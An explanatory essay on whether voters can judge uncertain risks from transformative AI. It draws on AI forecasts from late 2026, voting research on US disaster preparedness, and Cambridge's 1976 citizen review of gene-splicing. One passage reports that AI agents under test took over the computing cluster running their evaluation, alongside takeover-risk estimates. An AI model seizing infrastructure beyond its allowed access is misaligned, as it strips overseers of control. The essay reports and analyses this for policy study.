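# Political leaders, voters and transformative AI: can electorates weigh uncertain technological risks?

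## How elections deal with uncertain and distant dangers

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments disagree about whether to slow them down, supervise them or leave them alone. In a democracy, elected politicians make that decision, so it ultimately depends on voters, few of whom follow AI research. Political scientists have studied for decades how voters judge recessions, wars and floods, but they know much less about how voters judge a technology whose largest effects nobody has seen yet.

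Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general since September 2026. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now work for hours without help, and AI companies use them to build their successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured these abilities for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time human testers need. That length doubled every four months in METR's original results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November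 update, which adds far longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially. The models are weaker at judgement, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Inside OpenAI, agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though in *Research acceleration* (2026) the company still describes humans as central.

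Forecasts of decisive change rest on a feedback loop: if AI does AI research, better AI arrives sooner and does the research faster still. The field calls this recursive self-improvement. METR spent 11 weeks looking for it at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR put most of the speed-up down to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

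Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario "AI 2027". They now think it likely that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers that it would choose, working without humans, over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Before METR's report, even the group member with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that such AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

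Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, went further in a November lecture. He called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In his second lecture he saw "no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The US Congress elected in November 2026 sits until January 2029, so its members will be in office when the change comes if the AI Futures Project is right.

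Many informed people think forecasts of rapid, transformative AI are wrong. The philosopher Dan Williams separates these forecasts into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically very shortly after that. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) takes the claims seriously without treating them as settled, and critics have disputed each step. The writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI research is close to automation. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on test scores with records of real work, where models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives figures more than thirty times as long.

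The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepts that AI may take over every research task that someone can specify, but denies that an explosion would follow. In a September note, written before METR's assessment, he argued that people would still do the hard-to-formalise work between tasks, and that software firms had already let AI write nearly all their code without an explosion of output. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out the broader view that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet and still be a tool, not a separate species. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that gains concentrated in mathematics and coding will soon change the rest of society much.

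An outsider can't easily settle this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The forecasts have also shifted. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April 2026, the group had moved its dates for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, about a year and a half closer, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November it moved all its dates closer again. Forecasters should revise when the evidence changes, but a voter who checked twice in one year would have found quite different forecasts from the same group.

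### Distant, uncertain, unprecedented

People often say that democracies are bad at "long-term risks", a phrase that covers three largely unrelated difficulties. A risk can be hard to weigh because it is distant, such as a pension fund running dry in forty years, which an actuary can predict almost to the year. It can be hard to weigh because it is uncertain, such as a hurricane that may or may not hit a given city next summer, though the city can estimate the odds from a century of weather records. A risk can also be hard to weigh because nothing like it has ever happened, so there are no records to use.

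A standard formula separates the effect of a danger's probability from the effect of its distance in time. Economists weigh a future harm by multiplying its size by its probability and then discounting, which means shrinking the result for every year of delay. The weight is pH/(1+r)^t, where H is the size of the harm, p its probability, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. With a discount rate of 5%, a harm of 100 units with a 10% probability weighs about 2.3 units today if it is thirty years away and about 9.1 if it is two years away. The nearer date makes the harm count about four times as much, even though its probability is the same.

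An unprecedented risk creates a different problem for the formula, because nobody knows what value to give p. Christiano has no quantitative model of an AI takeover and no "reference class", meaning a set of similar past events that would give a frequency, and he calls any number a subjective opinion. His own estimate, for the case where companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, is something like a coin flip. He does see partial precedents. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would unfold in nearly the same way, except that these agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

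AI used to pose all of these difficulties. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) urged publics to decide whether anyone should build AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, but conceded that the worry would seem remote to many readers. The danger is still distant if Naam and Narayanan are right, but if the November 2026 forecasts are roughly right, it is no longer distant and only the other difficulties remain. Evidence that voters neglect the far future is therefore less relevant to AI than it was in 2024, and evidence about how they treat unfamiliar dangers is more relevant.

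Dangers that may arrive soon are also hard for elections to handle. Voters can correct a slow mistake over several elections, but they have at most one chance to prevent a mistake that plays out between two elections, and they must vote before they see its result.

### What voters reward

Voters often judge incumbents by what has already happened rather than by what their policies will bring about, which is known as retrospective voting. This requires little knowledge, since a voter needn't understand monetary policy to notice a lost job. Its defenders point out that it also disciplines governments in advance, because a leader who expects punishment for a recession will try to avoid one. It works less well for prevention, because when a safeguard succeeds, voters see what it cost but not the harm it prevented. The best-measured comparison is between disaster relief and disaster prevention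 in the United States. If humans lost control of AI, retrospective voting could fail altogether, because there might be no later election at which to punish anyone.

Voters also have little reason to study these dangers, a problem that political scientists call rational ignorance and that the economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). The expected gain from an informed vote is the difference the better candidate would make, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election. If that chance is one in ten million, a voter who values their own life at ten million dollars, and believes the election will determine whether they keep it, has an expected gain of one dollar from choosing well. That is less than the value of the evening they would need to read a technical report. The gain is much larger for voters who care about everyone else in the country,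 as many seem to, because it then includes the benefit to hundreds of millions of people. Downs's argument explains why most people won't read the report, but it doesn't show that they can't understand it.

People rely on shortcuts. They learn where a party, a union or a disliked industry stands and infer the rest. On AI, these cues can be hard to interpret. The Indian Express reported that in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A voter who distrusts AI companies would have to work out what it means that several of them want to slow down.

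Salience is how much an issue counts when people decide how to vote, as distinct from what they think about it. A large majority may favour strict rules on AI but still choose between candidates based on prices and immigration. Politicians know this, so they have little to fear from a lopsided poll on a low-salience issue.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels take an especially bleak view of how people vote in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They reject the "folk theory" of democracy, in which citizens form policy preferences and elect leaders to carry them out. They argue that most people vote from group and party loyalty and adopt their party's policy views afterwards. They also doubt that voters are good at judging incumbents on their record, because voters remember mainly the last months before an election and punish incumbents for things no incumbent controls. For example, they say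 that a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about three percentage points in the beach counties. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the case in 2018, along with other shark attacks, and found little reason to believe in the effect. The wider claim about group loyalty has much stronger support. Advocates of organised deliberation accept much of it as a description of ordinary campaigns, but reply that people reason better when they have time, balanced information and a reason to make the effort.

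### Representatives and populists

If voters won't study a risk, perhaps their representatives can do it for them. Edmund Burke made the classic case for this in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a member of parliament owes constituents his judgement as well as his effort, and serves them badly if he gives it up to their opinion. Political scientists call such a representative a trustee, and one who follows constituents' wishes a delegate. A trustee can act on a danger that voters have not noticed, which is attractive when the danger is technical and close. But the trustee needs good judgement about the matter and has to survive the next election. Burke withdrew from the 1780 contest in Bristol because his views on Irish trade and Catholic relief had lost him so much support there.

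Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite and claims to speak for the people. It occurs on the left and the right, and the term is descriptive here, since a populist can be correct about the elite. Not every complaint about concentrated power is populist. Lazar and Pascal, for example, object that a few people at a handful of companies are choosing a future for everyone, and they ask for democratic oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the private laboratories. That argument becomes populist when a speaker adds that the people already agree and that anyone who raises a complication is working for the other side. Whether such rhetoric crowds out technical debate or puts a neglected subject on the agenda has to be determined case by case.

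### Four tests and ten cases

Whether voters can weigh this risk is too vague a question to answer. It is easier to split it into four narrower tests, since an electorate can pass some and fail others.

| Test | An example of passing | An example of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Do voters hold a view on the risk? | People give much the same answer when a pollster changes the wording | The majority flips when the wording changes |
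| Does the view survive information and argument? | People still want a safeguard after hearing the best case against it | Support vanishes once they learn what the safeguard costs |
| Does it affect their vote? | A candidate loses supporters by opposing the safeguard | Voters favour the safeguard and re-elect its opponents for other reasons |
| Do they credit leaders for prevention? | A mayor who raised the levee gains votes although no flood came | The mayor loses votes over the tax that paid for the levee |

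Rational ignorance is a problem mainly for the tests of opinion and argument, low salience for the test of the vote, and retrospective voting for the test of credit. In the test of argument, people who change their minds after a good briefing may be showing that they can weigh the risks, and their change of mind is not evidence that they can't. It does show that the earlier poll was a poor guide to what they would want if they knew more.

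The evidence comes from ten cases, three of which are older and have known outcomes. Disasters in the United States recur, so researchers can compare spending with votes over many elections. Gene-splicing research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, posed an unprecedented danger in 1976, and the city asked residents with no training in biology to consider it. In Austria, Sweden and Finland, whole electorates or their parliaments had to decide on nuclear power, even though its worst accident was unlikely and experts disagreed about the technology.

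The other seven concern AI between 2023 and December 2026 and cover different stages of politics: opinion polls, the American fight over state AI laws, one congressional primary, local ballot measures on data centres, the British government, panels of ordinary residents, and the technical advice that legislators receive. The ten cases are not a random sample, and most come from the United States and Britain, so the share that pass would not show how often democracies in general would pass. China, which builds some of the strongest AI systems, has no competitive national elections to examine. It is also too early to tell whether the decisions people made in the AI cases were right.

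## Disaster preparedness in the United States: what voters reward

Floods, hurricanes and wildfires hit some part of the United States in every presidential term, and federal records show what the government spends in each county before and after them. Researchers can therefore check whether voters credit leaders for prevention, which nobody can yet do for AI. They separate relief, which the government pays out after a disaster, from preparedness, which it pays for beforehand and which includes flood barriers, firefighter training and evacuation plans. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared both kinds of spending with the results of five presidential elections. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. Much of the later work builds on that result or disputes it.

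### Five presidential elections

The elections ran from 1988 to 2004, and the data cover nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county, Healy and Malhotra added up federal relief and preparedness spending over the three years before the election. They took the damage to property and crops from a national database of natural disasters. Slightly simplified, the equation they estimated is:

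vote = county effect + year effect + b1 × damage + b2 × relief + b3 × preparedness + b4 × previous vote

The outcome is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party. Damage and spending are measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per resident, so that a few counties with very large payments don't dominate the result. The county effect accounts for anything about a place that stays the same between elections, such as being on the hurricane coast. The year effect accounts for national conditions, including recessions and unpopular presidents. The analysis therefore compares each county with itself to see whether the president's party did better there than usual after sending more money than usual.

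The president's party gained votes in counties that received more relief. In the fuller of the two main models, the coefficient for relief is 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 a head, the party gains about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, it takes about $27,000 of relief to gain one more vote. The coefficient for preparedness spending is −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so the true effect could easily be zero. A large positive effect is unlikely, because even the top of the 95% range, about 0.07, is less than a sixth of the coefficient for relief.

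Counties that had given the president's party one percentage point more of the vote at the previous election received 1.8% more relief, so the White House may have sent money where it already expected to do well. The equation controls for past votes and lasting loyalties, and matching similar counties gave much the same result, but neither method can remove bias from a president's private expectations about how a county will vote. Such a bias would make relief appear to win more votes than it does, but it wouldn't explain why preparedness won none.

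Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding a programme of grants to fire departments that was mostly about terrorism. Votes may not be the only cause, because officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from criticism of how the government had treated victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

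### What a dollar of preparedness saves

Healy and Malhotra used the same county records to estimate that each dollar of preparedness spending saved $7.37 in disaster damage in a single election cycle, which suggests that voters have good reason to value it. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over the previous two cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million, and dividing the saving by this cost gives $7.37.

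A levee lasts longer than one election cycle, but it wears out, and the money spent on it could have earned interest elsewhere. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, the savings in each cycle are worth about two-thirds of those in the cycle before, and all future savings total about $15.

The $15 estimate is rough, though people who cite it rarely mention this. The standard error of the damage estimate alone implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over the projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project in line would probably save less. Still, even $3 saved per $1 spent is a good return. By the central estimate, spending one more dollar per resident on preparedness before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

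### Cheques, levees and publicity

Voters fail to reward preparedness, despite its value for money, partly because relief often arrives as a cheque. Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from help for whole communities, such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments earned votes (the coefficients were 0.52 for payments and −0.05 for community help). Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so voters' apparent indifference to prevention may partly be indifference to public goods, whether provided before or after a disaster.

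The data fit several other explanations poorly. Projects that began and ended within one term earned presidents no credit either, so the reason isn't just that a levee may open under a successor. Relief in the final year had about the same effect as relief over three years, which counts against Achen and Bartels' argument that voters remember only the last months before an election. Larger projects did no better than small ones. The voters in the title are therefore myopic only in that they don't reward spending until the harm has happened. The study didn't measure news coverage, which is a serious gap because few people can have noticed preparedness spending, which came to $1.59 a head over the three years before the 2000 election.

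In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme designed to be noticed, Project Impact, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparation and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in those communities' counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, so something else about them may explain the difference, and Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive.

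A catastrophe can also make voters notice preparedness for a while. Experts described the levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state acted on a large scale only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The majority included voters in Los Angeles, who would get little direct protection from most of the work. In New Orleans, 30% of residents put levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. These figures exaggerate the drop because the two questions differed, but the concern probably did fade.

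Katrina also suggests that relief does not reliably win votes. The federal government sent the Gulf Coast more than $94.8 billion, but the president's party suffered heavy losses in the next two elections, perhaps because news coverage had concentrated on the bungled response in the first days. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that incumbents lost votes because of severe weather damage, but that voters reacted much more strongly to what officials did about it.

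### Suspicion as a sensible response

Healy and Malhotra blame the voters, but *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters produce the same result. Politicians in the model know more than voters about how likely a disaster is, and only they know whether they are corrupt. A corrupt politician profits from prevention projects and funds them even when they aren't needed. Voters in the model therefore treat prevention spending as a sign of corruption, as Hartmann (2023) explains in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*

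Suppose, for illustration, that one politician in five is corrupt and always builds a levee, because a friend gets the contract. Honest politicians build one only when a confidential forecast calls for it, which happens 30% of the time. A voter who sees a new levee but not the forecast should raise their estimate of the chance that its builder is corrupt from 20% to 45% (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.24)). Honest politicians foresee this, so some will not build a levee that the town needs. After a flood, anyone can see that people need help, so relief arouses less suspicion. Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model know that they are getting too little prevention, but they still re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more on it.

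Even a voter who suspects nobody has trouble recognising good prevention. Suppose careful leaders cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%, and a voter starts out thinking the incumbent is equally likely to be careful or careless. The chance of four years without a disaster is 0.99^4, or 0.961, under a careful leader and 0.95^4, or 0.815, under a careless one. After four such years, the voter should be only about 54% sure that the leader is careful (0.961 / (0.961 + 0.815)), even though a careful leader cuts the chance of a disaster during the term from about 18.5% to 3.9%. The voter would need to see more than fifty years without a disaster to be 90% sure.

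A disaster is much more informative. If at least one strikes during those four years, the probability that the leader is careful falls from 50% to about 18%. A sensible voter will therefore punish a disaster far more than they reward a quiet term, and will look for other evidence of competence. Relief is good evidence, because everyone can see the damage and whether help arrived. The voter in this example also knows the odds. For loss of control over AI, nobody has a record from which to calculate figures like the 5% and the 1%, so voters could learn even less from quiet years.

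Neither argument proves that American voters reason this way, and experiments give the corruption argument mixed support. In *Who Do You Trust?*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023) had people play a game in which citizens could pay to prevent a disaster. The leader knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leader less, and paid less, when the leader could profit from any excess.

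Hartmann asked people in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, to choose between invented candidates for parliament whose flood policies varied at random. Respondents preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But when they learned that a candidate's preparations had limited the damage, they valued this about as much as effective relief, which suggests they had doubted that preparedness would work. Hartmann found no sign that worries about corruption caused this doubt, and with floods so frequent, few people could have thought preparation unnecessary.

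### Benefits in 5 years or in 40

Prevention also means paying now for a benefit that comes later. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tested how much the delay itself reduces support. They told American adults that Social Security, the national pension programme, would run short of money, and described a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits modestly now to avoid much larger changes later. Some respondents read that the shortfall would come in 5 years, others in 10 or 40.

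In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), an early version of the article, Jacobs and Matthews found that support among the 1,067 people in the first wave was 0.101 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the benefits were 5 years away than when they were 40 years away. The effect is moderate, about the size of the difference between people with and without a college degree. Support in the 10-year group fell in between. Respondents noticed when the benefits would arrive, but they did not ask for larger benefits in return for a longer wait.

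People may discount future benefits because they care less about the future or because they doubt the benefits will ever come. In the earlier section's formula, pH/(1+r)^t, impatient people apply a high r, while doubtful people lower p as t grows. Jacobs and Matthews found that when the brief offered no assurance that the reform would work, moving the benefits from 5 to 40 years away cut willingness to pay by 18 points out of 100 among people who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money. The delay had no detectable effect on people with more confidence in how the government spends money.

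This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the delay effect because experimenters can't assign trust at random. The pattern also appeared only in the question about waste, not on the standard trust scale, and was clearest in one version of the experiment. Jacobs and Matthews reach the same conclusion in the published article, which draws on two waves of the survey. They attribute much of the discounting to doubts about whether a policy will work and whether later politicians will keep to it, and find little evidence of impatience.

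Institutions can reduce these doubts. Jacobs and Matthews (2013) reported in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that Americans in follow-up studies were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. People were also much more willing to pay a higher fuel tax for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Jacobs and Matthews returned to the question in a 2017 article on institutional rules and public investment. In Finland, Henrik Christensen and Lauri Rapeli (2021) had people choose between hypothetical policies that paid off sooner or later, and found them less short-sighted than voters are usually assumed to be.

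If transformative AI is only a few years away, voters would have a much shorter wait for the benefits of a safeguard. But those who think the government would waste the money or drop the policy would still have little reason to pay for one.

### What people say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the 2009 result most directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They point out that election returns show whom voters rewarded, not which policies they prefer. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using weighted, non-random samples. In 2021, 69% said prevention should have priority and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

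Respondents still favoured prevention when they also read arguments for relief. Gilens and colleagues gave half the sample nine reasons to prioritise prevention and asked for their opinion before presenting any reasons for relief. The other half read ten reasons for relief before those for prevention. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention was 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sets. The corresponding figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Possible corruption in prevention spending was not among the more persuasive reasons for relief, which counts against the suspicion of such corruption in Gailmard and Patty's model.

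They also tested how much credit voters give for each kind of spending. Each respondent rated four hypothetical governors seeking re-election, who differed in whether they had increased spending on prevention or relief. They told respondents that the governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief, the reverse of the pattern in the county returns.

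Earlier surveys had also found considerable support for preparedness. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino (2021) asked a national sample to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave preparedness 48%, far more than its share of actual federal spending. People who had lived through disasters did not have systematically different preferences. Bechtel and Mannino were trying to explain opposition to preparedness, which they linked partly to people misjudging how well it works. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same numbers as mass support, and the nearly even split supports their interpretation.

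### What politicians think voters want

Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about disaster prevention. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor (2022) told respondents what their state spent on preparedness and relief, and the average respondent thought both should be about six times as high. State legislators, however, wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention, and they gave more weight to support for relief, as Gilens and colleagues recount.

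Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and Jack Lucas (2023) found that local politicians in Canada were more supportive of long-term investments if they believed that voters don't focus on the short term. The belief may cause the support, or far-sighted politicians may assume that voters resemble them. Publicity can also change politicians' minds. Megan Mullin and Katy Hansen (2022) told a random selection of local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to back repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

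In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials they are wrong to think that voters won't reward spending on prevention, or will even punish it. He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the project isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain the losses it would prevent. Those conditions are demanding, and a project that meets them may still not win votes.

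### Survey answers against election returns

The surveys refute the conclusion many readers drew from the 2009 study, that Americans don't want prevention. Voters have views on disaster preparedness and keep them when they hear opposing arguments. But the surveys don't show that real leaders get credit for prevention. Respondents learned from the question whether a hypothetical governor had increased spending, and they had no opponent, party label or other issue to consider. Real voters would have to find out about a new levee themselves and remember it when they vote, while also considering other issues such as petrol prices.

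Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-preparedness measures (82%) that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots. Voters approved 75% of all legislature-referred measures on general-election ballots over a similar period, a rate at which about eight of the 11 would have passed. In the one case where the researchers compared a poll with a result, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported California's flood bonds shortly before the election, and 64.3% of voters then approved them. People evidently mean it when they tell pollsters they would pay for prevention. However, support for a levee bond doesn't show whether voters would reward a politician who had already built a levee.

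The 2009 result still holds on that fourth test. American voters failed it in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, when preparedness spending was small and few people heard about it. Project Impact and the hypothetical governors suggest that voters might pass if someone told them what their leaders had done. If Gailmard and Patty are right, voters also need to know that the danger was real, which requires a source they trust that doesn't profit from the spending. Such a source would be harder to arrange for AI than for floods, because AI companies hold much of the evidence.

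Healy and Malhotra suggested in 2009 that field experiments could show whether making preparedness more visible changes votes. Researchers could, for example, send voters in randomly chosen precincts an accurate account of what the incumbent had spent on prevention, then compare how those precincts vote with how others do.

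## Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976: residents decide on gene-splicing research

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge the risk that biologists at Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would accidentally create a new disease. There were no past cases from which to estimate that risk. The people who understood the work best wanted to do it, and they disagreed about how dangerous it was. The city gave the question to a small board of residents, none of whom did biological research, and then put almost all of their recommendations into law.

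### What scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from more than one source. They cut DNA at chosen points with proteins called restriction enzymes, join a piece to DNA from another organism and put the result into a living cell, which copies the combined DNA whenever the cell divides. The usual host was the bacterium *E. coli*, which grows easily in laboratories and also lives in the human gut.

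In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Berg to warn him against putting the virus's genes into a gut bacterium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how, in July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria a drug resistance that their species lacked, and joining animal-virus genes to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other.

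About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 and agreed on how to resume gene-splicing research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, then wrote guidelines based largely on that agreement. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and called for riskier experiments to use weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

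Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, with controlled entry and low air pressure to keep germs from escaping. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university placed its public notice in a local paper's classified advertisements and mentioned tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe the university's review. On 8 June 1976, the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which soon reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

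### From the hearing to the ordinance

Vellucci held the first hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. In recordings included in *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), an episode of the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, he asked for an "absolute 100% certain guarantee" that the research carried no risk. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist whose work was at stake, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Ptashne said the probability was extraordinarily low, and Clem told him he hadn't answered the question.

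Clem had a point, because a short run without accidents is weak evidence. After 1,000 harmless experiments, the true accident rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and nobody would have learned how bad an accident might be. But he also realised he couldn't evaluate the scientific risk himself, so he looked instead at how scientists had written the guidelines. He objected that people with a stake in an activity shouldn't also regulate it.

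Vellucci proposed banning the research for at least two years. On 7 July, the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and asked for a review board. The moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* (1976) by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. The group complained that experiments at lower containment levels, which it thought might be just as dangerous, could continue with almost no physical barriers.

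The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. When the board's report came before the council in January 1977, Vellucci asked for 90 more days and got 30, Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually*. On 7 February, the council, including Vellucci, voted nine to none to pass an ordinance.

### A board without advocates

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board's members and rejected two proposals for its makeup. The first was a mix of proponents, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and he told reporters that the result would resemble a "debating society" (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*). The second was a panel of biologists. Sullivan replied in his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that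 the city faced the question only because scientists disagreed, and that he would struggle to find knowledgeable scientists who hadn't already taken a view.

Sullivan named nine residents: the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who helped run a hospital, a former mayor, a former councillor, a neighbourhood activist and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University. Dalton counted eight members in January, while Distillations and Cambridge Day (2026) give seven. Some members may have left. The health commissioner, whom Sullivan had named chairman, no longer held that role by January, when the city had an acting commissioner.

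The board wasn't entirely free of advocates, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. It also wasn't a random sample, which organisers of modern citizens' assemblies try to approximate by drawing members by lot.

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research could harm public health in Cambridge. Members could hire consultants, examine laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' own safety committees. Sullivan allowed two months, but the board took more than four, meeting twice a week. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how members worked like a jury and cross-examined experts from both sides. They wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a demanding standard that, unlike Vellucci's guarantee, evidence could meet.

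Few voters would spend 100 hours studying gene-splicing, for the reasons Downs gives in his argument about rational ignorance. That argument hardly applies to a board of this size, because each member had roughly a one-in-eight share in the verdict, rather than one vote in millions, and the city brought the experts to them.

### What the board added

The board concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required all P3 experiments to use organisms that met at least the NIH's "EK2" standard, which in practice meant a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Institutions had to train all laboratory staff, test the organisms they made for antibiotic resistance, try to detect any that survived in workers' intestines, and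 report unusual illnesses to the city. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution.

The ordinance also created a city committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The city banned any experiment the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 organisms. If the NIH later relaxed its classification of an experiment, the city committee still had to approve it. The rules also applied to privately funded work, which the NIH guidelines didn't cover.

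Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board by the end, said the additions came from other groups' reports, and he traced the EK2 rule to a University of Michigan study. The board's achievement was to choose among experts' proposals. Hayes defended the EK2 rule as an extra precaution in case the NIH moved P4 experiments into P3 laboratories, and said it would place little burden on researchers.

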